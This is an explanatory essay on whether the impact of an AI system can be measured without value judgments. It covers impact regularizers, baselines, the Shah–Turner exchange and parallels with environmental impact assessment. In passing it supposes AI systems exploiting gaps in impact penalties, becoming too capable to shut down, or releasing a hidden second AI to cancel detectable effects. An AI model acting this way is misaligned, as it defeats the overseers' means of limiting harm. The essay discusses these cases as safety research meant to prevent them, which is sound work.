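# Can the impact of an AI system be measured without value judgments?

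## What is a low-impact AI, and what would a value-neutral measure of impact be?

A low-impact AI does its task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. AI safety researchers have pursued the idea for about a decade, because people who give a machine a task mention only a small part of what they care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example, in which a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands on the quickest route, so the robot knocks it over.

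The broken vase is a side effect, a change that an AI system causes but that is not part of its task. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has designed several measures of such effects, stresses in an interview on the podcast AXRP that the damage was unnecessary, since the robot could have gone round the vase. The designer could penalise broken vases, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every such disruption in advance. One of their suggestions was to penalise change itself. This requires an impact measure, a rule that assigns a number to how much an action or plan changes the world. If the rule could work from facts alone, it could protect the vase and the socket without the designer having to list them.

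The more powerful a system is, the more harm it can do while pursuing a goal. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, observe that shutting down the internet would satisfy the goal of filtering spam from one account. A low-impact AI would filter a few more messages and leave everything else alone. Krakovna calls this kind of work "minimalistic value alignment", in which the machine may not do exactly what people want but avoids catastrophe. The concern has since shifted from imaginary robots to language models that operate software. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces it from early work on side effects to current tests of whether such agents take risky actions.

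### The penalty formula

Most of the proposals belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A state describes the world at one moment, such as the positions of the robot, the box and the vase. An action is one move the system can make, such as a step to the left. A policy is the system's rule for picking an action in each state. A reward is a number that the designer attaches to each state, and training adjusts the policy until the system collects a high total reward.

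Designers bring in the impact measure by subtraction. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most published proposals. In simplified notation it reads:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the actual state and R_spec(s) is the reward the designer specified. The baseline, b, is the state of affairs to which s is compared, and the deviation measure, d, is the rule for measuring how far s is from b. The penalty weight, λ ≥ 0, sets how much reward the system gives up to avoid one unit of impact. The whole subtracted term is the impact regularizer, and the system trains on R(s) instead of R_spec(s). Armstrong and Levinstein had earlier written a formula of the same form, but they capped the reward for the task and left the penalty uncapped, so that success at the task could never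 offset unlimited impact.

Suppose moving the box earns 10 points and taking the detour round the vase loses 1 point for the extra time. Moving the box counts as 2 units of deviation, and breaking the vase adds 5 more. The direct route then scores 10 − 7λ, the detour scores 9 − 2λ, and standing still scores 0. The robot breaks the vase if λ is below 0.2 and takes the detour if λ is between 0.2 and 4.5. Above 4.5 it stands still, because the penalty also applies to moving the box, the one change the designer asked for. Lindner and colleagues repeat a warning from Armstrong and Levinstein that the range of λ that works can be very small and hard to find safely.

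### Four choices inside the formula

Someone had to decide that a broken vase counts for 5 and a moved box for 2. The formula does not specify which features of the world the state describes, which baseline to use, how to compute the deviation, or how heavily to penalise it.

The designer must first choose how to describe the state, because d can measure only differences in what the description includes. If the designer records only the positions of the robot and the box, a room with a smashed vase and a room with a whole one are the same state, so d registers no impact when the robot smashes the vase. If the designer records everything, every movement of the robot counts as an impact because it displaces air. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is unchanging under one description and constantly changing under another.

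Amodei and colleagues reject the obvious baseline, the room's initial state, because a robot with that baseline would resist every source of change, including the actions of other people in the room. Most later work compares the outcome with what would have happened if the system had taken no action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which reviews this literature, notes that the baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. Inaction may be terrible, and Lindner and colleagues point out that if the system is driving a car on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash.

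Lindner and colleagues illustrate the choice of deviation measure with a chemical plant run by an AI system, whose reward rises with the rate of production. The penalty is the mass of waste released, compared with an idle plant. Several reactions yield the product, and some give off harmless waste such as oxygen while others give off poison. A penalty on mass steers the system towards the reaction that produces the least waste by mass, even when most of that waste is toxic. No value of λ fixes this, because a high value stops production and a low value leaves the risk of a toxic release in place.

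The penalty weight, λ, converts impact into units of reward, since the two are rarely measured in the same units. Developers usually tune it by hand, starting high and lowering it until the system does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts while the system runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. The designer presumably then has to choose a tolerable rate of violations instead of a weight.

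### What "value-laden" means

A category is value-laden when nobody can apply it without information about what people want or care about. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the term with a cure for cancer. If the cure raises the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, that probably matters little. If it raises serotonin by 5% and this markedly alters the patient's emotional life, most people would call that an important side effect. The percentage is the same in both cases, and a laboratory could measure both changes equally well. An AI system might learn from biology alone that serotonin affects mood, but it could not learn from biology that a change of mood matters more than a change in a thyroid reading. Under countless other possible goals, the ranking would be reversed.

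"Important", "harmful" and "poisonous" are value-laden in this sense, while "five per cent" and "two tonnes" are not. Proponents of impact measures hope that "how much changed" is value-neutral too, and that a penalty on change in general would be simpler to specify than a penalty on bad change. This hope was in doubt from the start. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that, physically speaking, everything an AI system does or fails to do has some impact, and that they really want "no important impact", which relies on the same value-laden word they needed to explain.

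### Three things "neutral" can mean

People who argue about neutral measures do not all mean the same thing by "neutral", so an argument that rules out one kind of neutrality may not rule out another.

The strictest version is a value-free measure, which uses no information about what anyone wants. One example is the mass of waste from the chemical plant. Two engineers with opposite opinions about pollution would get the same mass. But values may have influenced the choice to measure the waste's mass rather than its toxicity.

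An impartial measure takes aims into account without favouring any of them. Armstrong and Levinstein sketch one that uses a large set of utility functions, each of which scores outcomes according to a possible goal. For each function, they compare the expected score if the AI system was switched on with the expected score if it was not. The largest difference becomes the penalty, so the system counts as low-impact only if it does not change the expected score much under any function in the set. The designer does not have to decide which goal is right but still has to choose which goals to include, and Armstrong and Levinstein want the set to contain more or less everything that humans may really care about.

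The weakest version requires only that the measure need far less information about values than full alignment, which would mean giving a system a complete account of what people want. It emerged from an exchange beneath Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019). In that post, a robot can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it on the way. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. If it is ordinary water, anyone can refill the bucket from the pool. If a technician has balanced the salts for an industrial process, undoing the spill takes hard work. If the water is from a dead husband's last bath, nobody can undo the spill. The splash is physically the same in all three cases. Armstrong adds that a robot that left every bucket alone to be safe would be useless, since almost any action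 does irreparable harm by the standards of some conceivable goal.

Armstrong concluded that a measure of low impact must include some human preferences. Krakovna replied that impact measures can depend on values, as long as they need less input about preferences than teaching a machine what people value in general. Armstrong agreed, because people with very different values can still agree about what counts as low impact. Alex Turner, who developed one of the best-known measures, thought the example of a bucket of water missed the point. He argued that designers should prevent AI systems from taking away people's power to get what they want, and that they can work toward this without deciding what the water is worth.

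On AXRP, Krakovna went further and said that a value-free and useful measure is "probably not possible", crediting the point to Rohin Shah, another safety researcher. Krakovna also doubted that this matters much. Krakovna therefore gives up the strictest kind of neutrality but keeps the weakest, and the bucket example is a serious problem for a value-free measure but not for this position.

### Why anyone wants neutrality

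The main reason for wanting a value-neutral measure is redundancy. Designers want an impact penalty as a backstop in case they have failed to give the system the right values. Suppose they train a model of human preferences, and it omits the value people place on vases. If the same model supplies both the reward and the penalty, the robot breaks the vase and receives no penalty. A penalty calculated without the model would still register the damage.

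In 2018 Turner made it a formal requirement that an impact measure be "value-agnostic", meaning objective and not value-laden. A measure of the share of originally reachable states that the system can still reach would qualify, but a neural network that compares two states and scores how much "bad change" has occurred would not. Turner also argued that a measure that reliably distinguished good change from bad would already amount to a complete account of human values, so designers who had one could have the system maximise it directly and skip the penalty. Turner has since dropped this way of grading measures, but the second argument does not depend on the rest of the scheme. The less a measure relies on learned values, the less of their error it inherits, so even the weakest kind of neutrality gives some protection.

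Krakovna sees a benefit even in a penalty that draws on preferences, because keeping it as a separate term would make the system's reward easier for people to interpret.

A value-free penalty is useful only if change tends to be bad. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences, and Lindner and colleagues say the whole approach rests on this assumption. It is an assumption about values, even if the formula doesn't mention them. It is plausible for a tidy living room but much less so for a polluted river. Lindner and colleagues imagine the system at the chemical plant discovering a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. People would want the system to use it, but the regularizer would discourage that.

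### The comparison with environmental assessment

Governments have faced versions of these choices since 1970, when the US National Environmental Policy Act took effect. Environmental impact assessment is the legally required study of a project's likely environmental effects before an authority approves it. The practice is still spreading. A treaty now in force provides for assessments in ocean areas beyond national jurisdiction, according to IUCN's *From Entry into Force to Early Implementation* (2026).

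The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) set out the steps in its *Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment Best Practice* (1999). Consider a mine that would take over part of the home range of local deer, a case from IAIA's *Assessing Significance in Impact Assessment of Projects* (2016). Screening determines whether the mine needs an assessment, and in how much detail. Scoping identifies the issues that are likely to be important, perhaps the deer and the people who hunt them for food. Assessors also examine alternatives to the proposal. They then establish the baseline, meaning environmental conditions without the project, which Wang and Pan (2025) list as a separate stage. Next, they predict how much habitat the mine will remove, and for how long. Mitigation covers measures to avoid, reduce or offset the damage, such as restoring some of the land after the mine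 closes. Significance is the judgment of whether the damage that remains after mitigation is acceptable. An authority then approves or rejects the mine, and monitoring follows.

The assessment process corresponds closely to the formula. Scoping determines which features of the world are counted. The baseline plays the same role in both, and prediction estimates the deviation from it. Significance and the final approval together correspond to λ, since that is where somebody decides how much damage the project's benefits can justify. Assessors have also made these choices for real mines and dams, under scrutiny from the public and the courts, whereas Krakovna tested relative reachability, an early impact measure, in gridworlds, which are simulations about as complex as a board game.

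But an assessment ends in advice to people. IAIA describes project approvals as political decisions that the assessment informs. Similarly, *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, reports that in May 2025 the US Supreme Court called the American statute "purely procedural", a cross-check on agencies and not a roadblock. An assessor can therefore report lost habitat in hectares and noise in decibels and leave an official to weigh one against the other. A regularizer has to produce a single number, and the machine acts on it without an official's review. This difference limits what environmental practice can prove. If assessors mix facts with values, they may do so only because their job is to help somebody decide what is acceptable. Cases where they tried and failed to separate the two are much better evidence.

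The comparison is weakest when it comes to optimisation. Mining companies also have an interest in making a project look harmless, and the IAIA principles provide for independent checks and a review of the finished report. But a company proposes a few designs, while training can try an enormous number of policies and keep whichever scores best. Yudkowsky's essay *Low impact* explains that if the best plan without a penalty had a high impact, the best plan with one may be a similar plan that exploits a gap in the definition. A human reviewer who read that the chemical plant had halved its waste by mass would probably ask what the remaining waste was. Training against the same figure would favour the poisonous reaction because its waste weighs less.

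## Can "impact on everything" stand in for impact on what people value?

Yudkowsky accepts that "bad side effect" is value-laden but argues that a penalty may not need the concept. Even if an AI system had an excellent scientific model of the world, an explanation in that model's terms of which changes are bad would be long and full of exceptions, whereas "any change" takes two words. Yudkowsky compares this to a library of every possible book, which takes less information to describe than a library of one particular book, because a short rule can generate every book but specifying one requires its full text. The library of every book also contains that particular book, just as the set of all changes contains every bad one.

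*Safe impact measure*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, treats an action's impact on everything (E) as an upper bound on its impact on everything people care about (V). V is complicated and value-laden, while E might be simple. If V can never exceed E, a system that keeps E small also keeps V small, without anyone having to write V down. For this to work, E must have no gaps that let a "low-impact" action destroy a lot of value. It must also raise few enough false alarms that some plans still count as low-impact. Arbital's strict test for gaps is that the measure should hold up even if the machine suddenly gained perfect control over every particle in the universe.

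The article also uses a thought experiment about aliens. If a species that makes decisions in nonhuman ways tried to solve the same problem, it seems easy to imagine that humans would find its solution safe too. In that case the solution could hardly depend on human values. Turner's 2018 list of requirements included a similar idea, that humans, aliens and even intelligent patterns inside a simple computer simulation might all agree on one definition of impact.

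The alien argument appeals to intuition and is most convincing for the largest disasters. Aliens and humans would presumably both object to a machine that dismantled their planet, but they have no obvious reason to agree about vases or serotonin.

The upper bound has two weaknesses, and physics contributes to both. First, when E is large, V may be large or small, so the bound is useful only if some worthwhile actions have a small E. Second, even a measure that registers every change people care about may register some of the worst ones as tiny, in which case V exceeds E and the bound fails.

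### Sneezes and hurricanes

The simplest version of E counts how many things an action influences. Arbital calculates that a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon towards it by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. By the same reasoning, every sneeze has a tiny gravitational effect on atoms in distant galaxies. Any decision eventually influences everything that light from it could reach, so all actions get the same maximum score.

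A penalty that is equal for all actions cannot affect which one the system picks. For the robot with the box, the direct route earned 10 points and the detour round the vase earned 9. If every action has the maximum impact M, the direct route scores 10 − λM and the detour scores 9 − λM. Standing still scores −λM, because even a decision to stay put moves electrons in the robot's circuits. The robot therefore breaks the vase whatever λ is. If the designer exempts standing still from the penalty, the robot stands still when λM is above 10 and breaks the vase when it is below 10, so no value of λ makes it take the detour.

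Yudkowsky warns that tests might not reveal this failure. A weak system models only a few direct consequences of each action, so it predicts that most of its actions leave most of the world unchanged, and the penalty works as intended. As the system learns more physics, it discovers that all its actions affect everything, and the penalty no longer distinguishes between them. By then the system may be too capable to shut down. Lindner and colleagues also expect the problem to grow as a system gets better at prediction. They advise against limiting that ability, because a system has to foresee side effects to avoid them.

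E could instead measure how far each particle ends up from where it would have been if the system had done nothing. The sneeze's pull on the Moon then counts for almost nothing, as it should. But the weather is chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting conditions grow into large ones. A year after a sneeze, molecules all over the planet are in different places than they would have been. The same is true a year after someone deliberately creates a hurricane, so the two actions score about the same.

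A butterfly's wingbeat may change all the weather on Earth a year from now, and a person may deliberately send a hurricane into a city. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Krakovna how the two cases differ, apart from the fact that people care about only one of them. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that chaos can also change who is born, since lifting a finger could alter the weather and so delay a conception by a few seconds.

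Lindner and colleagues expect a system in a chaotic environment either to do nothing or, at a lower λ, to act under a penalty that cannot distinguish serious harm from random disturbance. They make an exception for environments that are sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon. A heavy penalty on those actions does little to stop a system from working normally, unlike a heavy penalty on moving about, which almost every task requires.

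### Coarse variables and probabilities

Armstrong and Levinstein try to avoid these problems by ignoring fine detail. They would describe the world with millions or even billions of large-scale variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They would treat any two worlds with the same rounded readings as the same world, so the sneeze's pull on the Moon would not count as an impact. They want enough variables that no AI system could gain great power without changing some of them.

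Armstrong and Levinstein also compare probabilities instead of single courses of events. They imagine an election so close that one capricious voter decides it. An AI system makes this voter's breakfast and serves apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason the voter chooses Alice over Bob. Alice wins. The effect is large, but any number of trifles could have swung such a close election, so Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to call the breakfast high-impact. They ask what a forecaster could have predicted in advance from knowing that the system was on. For "off" to have a probability at all, they suppose that the signal that starts the system passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. One version of their measure is:

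impact = the largest value, over all v, of | P(v | on) − P(v | off) |

Here v is one complete set of readings, and the bars mean that only the size of the difference counts.

This answers Filan without mentioning what people care about. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city has a 5% chance of being hit by a hurricane next year. An AI system doing ordinary work changes which storms form, but a forecaster who knew it was on would still say 5%, so the difference is zero. A system that steers a storm towards the city raises the chance to 99%, a difference of 94 percentage points. The two systems differ in what they make predictable, which is a matter of evidence. Lindner and colleagues considered the approach promising in 2021 but knew of nobody who had turned it into a working regularizer.

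The result depends on how the formula combines the differences, though. Suppose the list also contains 40 unrelated yes-or-no variables, each with even odds. Any complete set of readings now has a probability of less than one in a trillion, so the largest difference is at least that small, and the steered hurricane seems to have no impact. Adding up the differences over all sets of readings and halving the total gives 0.94 again. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the largest difference only as an example and say that softer versions might work.

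Yudkowsky worries that to penalize foreseeable effects is to confuse the world with somebody's knowledge of it, and asks whether a system could release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. The answer depends on which variables the penalty tracks. The poison might raise the risk of death for each of a million residents by only one in a thousand. If the penalty tracks each resident's survival separately, every variable changes only by that small amount, but if it tracks total deaths, the forecast rises by about a thousand.

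So somebody has to choose the variables. Armstrong and Levinstein advise against using the system's own electricity consumption, which directly reveals that the system is on, but they accept a whole county's consumption if the system's share is too small to detect. Io's rotation can be a useful variable even if nobody cares about it. The variables don't need careful definitions either, since "the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange" can mean whatever signal comes down a particular wire. A broad enough list could perhaps capture the impact of a machine that reorganises the planet, the danger Armstrong and Levinstein have in mind, without anyone judging what is important.

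A measure that tracks only coarse variables would not protect the vase, because a robot can break a vase, or poison a single patient, without visibly affecting the air pressure in Dhaka or share prices in Shanghai. Designers who want to prevent those harms have to add vases and patients to the list, and they know to do so because they know what people value. Lindner and colleagues add that some coarse variables, such as local weather, are themselves chaotic, and that an advanced system might improve its predictions by changing how it represents the world, in which case the designers would no longer choose the level of detail.

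Naiff and Goel argue, with an example from earlier work, that a designer cannot take the list from nature by choosing large objects such as animals, mountains and planets. In the example, an AI system predicts that because its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, the orbits of the planets will shift noticeably within a billion years. The system can estimate the shifts, so comparing probabilities does not remove them. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial in comparison. All living people together weigh very roughly 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth. The second weakness of the upper bound is therefore that it registers every death but gives all of them together almost no weight.

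### Doing without a list

Armstrong and Levinstein also sketch measures that need no list of variables. One treats an action as low-impact if nobody could later detect it. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no record of them remains, they probably had little effect on the present. To quantify this, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal forecaster who receives randomly chosen data about the world 50 years from now. They ask what share of all the data the forecaster needs before the data received are ten times as probable if the system was on as if it was off, or the reverse. If the system has transformed the world, a tiny share is enough. They acknowledge that the factor of ten is arbitrary, but it doesn't favour any particular kind of future.

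A still more abstract proposal compares the shapes of two probability distributions over future worlds. A powerful AI system may concentrate probability on the few futures that suit its goal, whereas without the system the probability is spread over many. Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard way to compare distributions, fails here because it becomes infinite when something has zero probability in one distribution but not in the other. Worlds in which the system is on have zero probability if it is off. Other divergences stay finite, but Armstrong and Levinstein admit that a system might produce a distribution with a reassuring shape even though the worlds it makes likely are all optimised for its goal.

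Both proposals come close to being value-free, but they measure something other than harm. A hit song leaves traces in millions of recordings and memories, while the murder of a hermit may leave hardly any. Comparing shapes also requires choosing what to count, because features such as the spread of a distribution depend on how we measure the distance between possible worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that many natural measures of this distance will give similar results.

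### Why similarity needs weights

The deviation measure in the penalty formula also has to determine which worlds are close together. Logic alone cannot settle this, as a room with a vase and a window shows. It can be in four states:

| State | Is the vase whole? | Is the window shut? | Do those two answers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
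| D | no | no | yes |

Let A be the baseline, and let the deviation be the number of answers that change. If the designer records the vase and the window, breaking the vase (C) gives a deviation of 1, and breaking the vase and opening the window (D) gives 2. If the designer records the vase and the agreement, C gives 2 and D gives 1, so a robot that has broken the vase can halve its penalty by opening the window. Both descriptions contain the same information, because anyone who knows about the vase and the agreement can work out whether the window is open. If the designer records all three answers, every pair of states differs in exactly two of them, so a room with an open window is as far from the baseline as a room with a smashed vase.

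The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a general version of this in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969). If every way of sorting the states into those that have a property and those that lack it counts as a property, then four states give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 properties, because each state can either have a property or lack it. A and C share 4 of these, because both must have a shared property, while B and D may each have it or not. A and B also share 4, as does every other pair. Another 4 properties belong to neither member of a pair, and the remaining 8 distinguish the two. With n states there are 2ⁿ properties, and any two states share 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

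Watanabe called this the ugly duckling theorem because, by this count, a swan is as similar to a duckling as one duckling is to another. People who find two ducklings more alike must give some properties more weight than others, and Watanabe concluded that these weights come from outside logic.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman reached a similar conclusion in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), arguing that calling two things similar tells us little until somebody specifies in what respect. In his example, a bystander at an airport may compare luggage by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination, so which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why.

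Excluding artificial properties, such as the agreement between a vase and a window, is harder than it looks, as Goodman had already shown. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "Grue" sounds contrived because its definition mentions a date, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", would need the date to define "green".

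Armstrong and Levinstein ran into this problem when they considered letting an AI system learn what "low impact" means in situations where a second AI system is off, and then apply the concept when the second system is on. One concept that fits all the training cases is "nothing happens if the other system is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on". They found no easy way to rule this concept out.

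The best defense of neutrality is that the weights can come from something other than logic or values. One possible source is naturalness. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that physicists try to discover the most basic ones. Another possible source is prediction. Knowing that the vase is broken helps a forecaster predict water on the floor, and knowing that the window is open helps predict a cold room, but knowing only that the two answers disagree helps with neither. A system that weighted properties by how useful they are for prediction would largely ignore the agreement column, so the robot would gain nothing by opening the window.

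This reply succeeds against the theorem, which shows that an impact measure needs weights but doesn't specify where they come from. The reply doesn't show that weights from physics or prediction would make the measure safe. Yudkowsky gives the example of a human brain frozen in the hope of reviving the person later. By many natural standards, the brain resembles a rock more than a living person. Whether an AI system should take care not to damage it depends on why people value persons. On AXRP, Krakovna suggested that human preferences could enter an impact measure through how it represents the world, the weights it assigns, or both.

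### Oxygen and poison

Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant that shows what can go wrong with an objective weight. Their example has no numbers, so the figures here are invented. The plant can stand idle or use one of two reactions, each earning 100 points of reward a day. The penalty is λ per tonne of waste.

| Option | Reward | Waste per day | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand idle | 0 | none | 0 |
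| Reaction 1 | 100 | 50 tonnes of oxygen | 100 − 50λ |
| Reaction 2 | 100 | 2 tonnes of poisonous gas | 100 − 2λ |

No value of λ leads the system to choose the reaction that releases oxygen. At any λ above zero, the poisonous reaction scores higher. It also scores higher than standing idle until λ reaches 50, when the plant shuts down. Mass is a simple physical quantity and is useful for prediction, but measuring impact by mass does not protect the people downwind.

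Suppose the designer counts each tonne of poison as k tonnes. The second reaction then scores 100 − 2kλ, and the system chooses oxygen once k is above 25. The designer could take k from toxicology, for example from lethal doses. Lethal doses are facts, but the designer has to decide which organisms' deaths to count. Oxygen kills many bacteria that live without it, and if those bacteria tolerated the poisonous gas, using their lethal doses would favour the reaction that produces it.

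A defender of neutrality might try measuring proportional change instead. The atmosphere contains about 10¹⁵ tonnes of oxygen, so another 50 tonnes make no noticeable difference, whereas 2 tonnes of a gas that hardly exists in nature are a large proportional increase. The right reaction therefore gets the smaller penalty, without any information about what people want. A harmless new gas would be penalized just as heavily as a poisonous one, but the upper bound allows false alarms of that kind. A more serious flaw is that the penalty would fall as pollution rose. If the air already contained a lot of the poison, another 2 tonnes would be a small proportional change, even though the people breathing it might be close to a lethal dose.

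The example shows that a designer who tries physical quantities until one protects people is using knowledge of what people value to choose it, even if the finished formula never mentions those values. It does not prove that every value-free measure fails. Lindner and colleagues treat the penalty as a rough substitute for the part of the reward that would specify how to treat everything outside the task. That part depends on whether a change is good or bad as well as on its size.

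### The exchange between Shah and Turner

In the comments on Alex Turner's 2018 list of requirements, Turner and Rohin Shah argued over whether any measure could escape these difficulties. Shah proposed another requirement, that the measure alone should rule out every scenario of human extinction while still letting AI do most of what people already used it for. He doubted that a measure could meet it without some knowledge of values. If people had cared enormously about being better than machines at games, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated top human players at Go, would have been a catastrophe, and a value-free measure could not have detected that.

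Turner answered that a low-impact system could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, for instance by switching it off. Someone could insist that a single defeat would be a catastrophe, but Turner thought human goals "are simply not of this form". Actual catastrophes, unlike harmless events, destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals. Here Turner was already moving from measures based on the state of the world to measures based on the options that remain open.

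Wei Dai, another participant, suggested a real goal of the form Turner had dismissed: never to cause an instance of extreme suffering, even inside a computer simulation. Turner conceded that impact measures do nothing to prevent suffering in simulated minds, but called this a separate problem and doubted that people really hold such an absolute goal. Turner also pointed out that humanity would already have failed if the goal were that extreme suffering should never happen.

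Turner also objected that the Go example was not value-agnostic and that AlphaGo's objective impact was arguably minuscule. Shah replied that this was the point, since a world that cared about Go would have suffered a catastrophe with a minuscule objective impact. Shah then argued that either "impact" is a value-laden concept, or a measure of it will fail to prevent some catastrophe or will stop the AI from doing anything useful.

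Turner wondered whether this criticism was falsifiable and asked for a terrible scenario with a low objective impact, saying he had "yet to see one". Shah answered elsewhere that Go was only an illustration and that the underlying claim could be tested. That seems right, because a single measure that was objective, safe and useful would refute the claim. The Go example is harder to test. As Armstrong observed of the bucket, almost any action does irreparable harm by the standards of some conceivable goal, so no useful value-free measure is safe for every goal. Turner needed a measure that was safe only for the values people actually have. But a designer has to know something about those values to check that a measure meets this lower standard.

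Whether anyone can meet Turner's challenge depends on what "objective impact" means. If it means displaced mass, the orbit example meets the challenge, because human extinction would be negligible by that measure. Turner had other measures in mind, and critics offered more speculative cases against those. One commenter imagined a hidden second AI that takes over unused resources in space and cancels every effect the measure could detect. Turner replied that releasing such an AI would greatly change what the original system could achieve, so a measure based on options would penalise it. In a comment reprinted in Turner's *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked whether a gradual loss of human control would involve any more objective impact than the outcomes people intend.

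Shah's other example was a penalty that makes a system useless. Suppose a system can earn at most 1 point for its task and gets 0 for doing nothing. The impact penalty is 2 for every action and 0 for doing nothing. Any action then scores at most 1 − 2 = −1, so the system never acts. The penalty is objective and perfectly safe, and Shah argued that it met everything on Turner's list except the requirement that the concept should feel natural. Although the penalty is the same for every action, Shah counted the rule that bigger and less reversible impacts should be penalized more as satisfied, because the system never has any impact. Turner replied that by Shah's own account the penalty failed the list. Shah's complaint was that nothing on the list directly required the AI to be able to do things. The counting measure that gives every action the maximum score also keeps the system from acting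 if doing nothing is exempt and λ is high.

Neither Shah nor Turner claimed to have settled the matter. Shah said that the argument was not a proof. Turner warned that it is often hard to tell "it really can't be done" from "I don't presently see how to do it", and blamed similar pessimism for some of the field's earlier difficulties. Shah then restated the claim more cautiously, as an argument that anyone who proposes an impact measure should be able to answer.

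Turner wrote in a comment that the list should not be the field's "guiding star" and that Shah's three requirements (objectivity, safety and usefulness) were "about right". He formally dropped the list later, in July 2020.

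## Has environmental assessment separated the size of an effect from its importance?

Weight was a poor measure of the chemical plant's impact because two tonnes of waste can matter more than fifty. American officials faced the same difficulty in 1970, when the National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to give "unquantified environmental amenities and values" appropriate consideration alongside costs and engineering, but did not specify how. One research team responded with a method that kept the size of an effect separate from its importance, while another combined the two into a single total.

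### The Leopold matrix

Leopold, Clarke and colleagues (1971) proposed a large table, now called the Leopold matrix, in the US Geological Survey circular *A Procedure for Evaluating Environmental Impact*. The table's columns list 100 actions that a project may involve, such as blasting or building roads, and its rows list 88 features of the environment, such as erosion or fish. Each of the 8,800 boxes stands for the effect of one action on one feature, but the team expected a typical project to need only 25 to 50 of them.

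In each box that applies, the assessor writes two numbers from 1 to 10. Magnitude is the scale or extent of the effect, and importance is how much the effect matters in that place. Leopold and colleagues thought magnitude could be "factual and unbiased" and wanted assessors to keep their preferences out of it. They accepted that importance would generally rest on the assessor's value judgment. They expected assessors to disagree, and hoped two separate numbers would show why.

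Their first example is an imaginary set of bridges over rivers with loose banks. The bridges cause a lot of erosion, so the magnitude is 6 or more. But the rivers already carry plenty of sediment and can carry more without much harm, so the importance is only 1 or 2. Another example is a real proposal to mine phosphate in Los Padres National Forest in California, where blasting might disturb the endangered California condor. The birds' main nesting area was some miles away, and the team called the magnitude moderate but gave the importance the highest possible score because the condor's survival was at stake.

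| Action and feature | Magnitude | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges and erosion | 6 | 2 |
| Blasting and condors | 5 | 10 |

A ranking by magnitude would put riverbank erosion above the effect on condors. Leopold and colleagues would have objected to such a ranking, because they warned that no two boxes in a matrix are "precisely equatable". A 6 for erosion and a 5 for condors have no common unit. The team allowed comparisons of the same box under two versions of a project, but deliberately gave no overall rating.

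The matrix could be useful without one. Trucks driving to the mine also scored 5 and 10 for their effect on condors, and a reviewer who saw those scores could ask the company how it could reduce that effect. If condors fly only by day, the company could send its trucks at night.

Even the magnitudes were less factual than the team hoped. Leopold and colleagues gave the effect of sulphur fumes on condors a magnitude of 5 while admitting that they did not know what it would be. They gave chemical spills a 1 because spills would be rare, so the number combined the size of an effect with its likelihood. They also had to choose whether to list the condor under endangered animals or under "aesthetics and human interest". They chose the latter and warned against using both. This choice does little harm in a table without a total, but if somebody added up the boxes, entering the condor twice would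 double its weight.

### The Battelle system and its thousand points

A team at Battelle Columbus Laboratories in Ohio developed a method for the US Bureau of Reclamation, which builds dams in the American West. The method adds the scores for separate effects into a total. Ponce's *The Battelle Environmental Evaluation System for Water Resource Planning* describes its 78 parameters, which include dissolved oxygen in rivers, employment and a sense of "mystery".

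For each parameter, a curve converts a measurement into a quality score, V, between 0 (very poor) and 1 (very good). The team then shared 1,000 importance points among the parameters. The impact of a project is the change in quality multiplied by the points, added up over all parameters:

impact = Σ wᵢ · (Vᵢ with the project − Vᵢ without it)

Here wᵢ is the number of points for parameter i. The result can be positive, unlike the penalty on an AI system, because a dam may improve some things.

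The curves already contain judgments. *An Analysis of the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (Grebing, 1973) gives possible values for oxygen in an earlier draft of the system. Water with 7 milligrams of oxygen per litre scores 1 for quality, while 5 milligrams scores 0.5, 3 scores 0.15 and 1 scores 0.05. A fall from 7 to 5 therefore lowers the quality score five times as much as a fall from 3 to 1. Biologists can measure how fish respond to each level, but somebody has to decide that "quality" means quality for fish.

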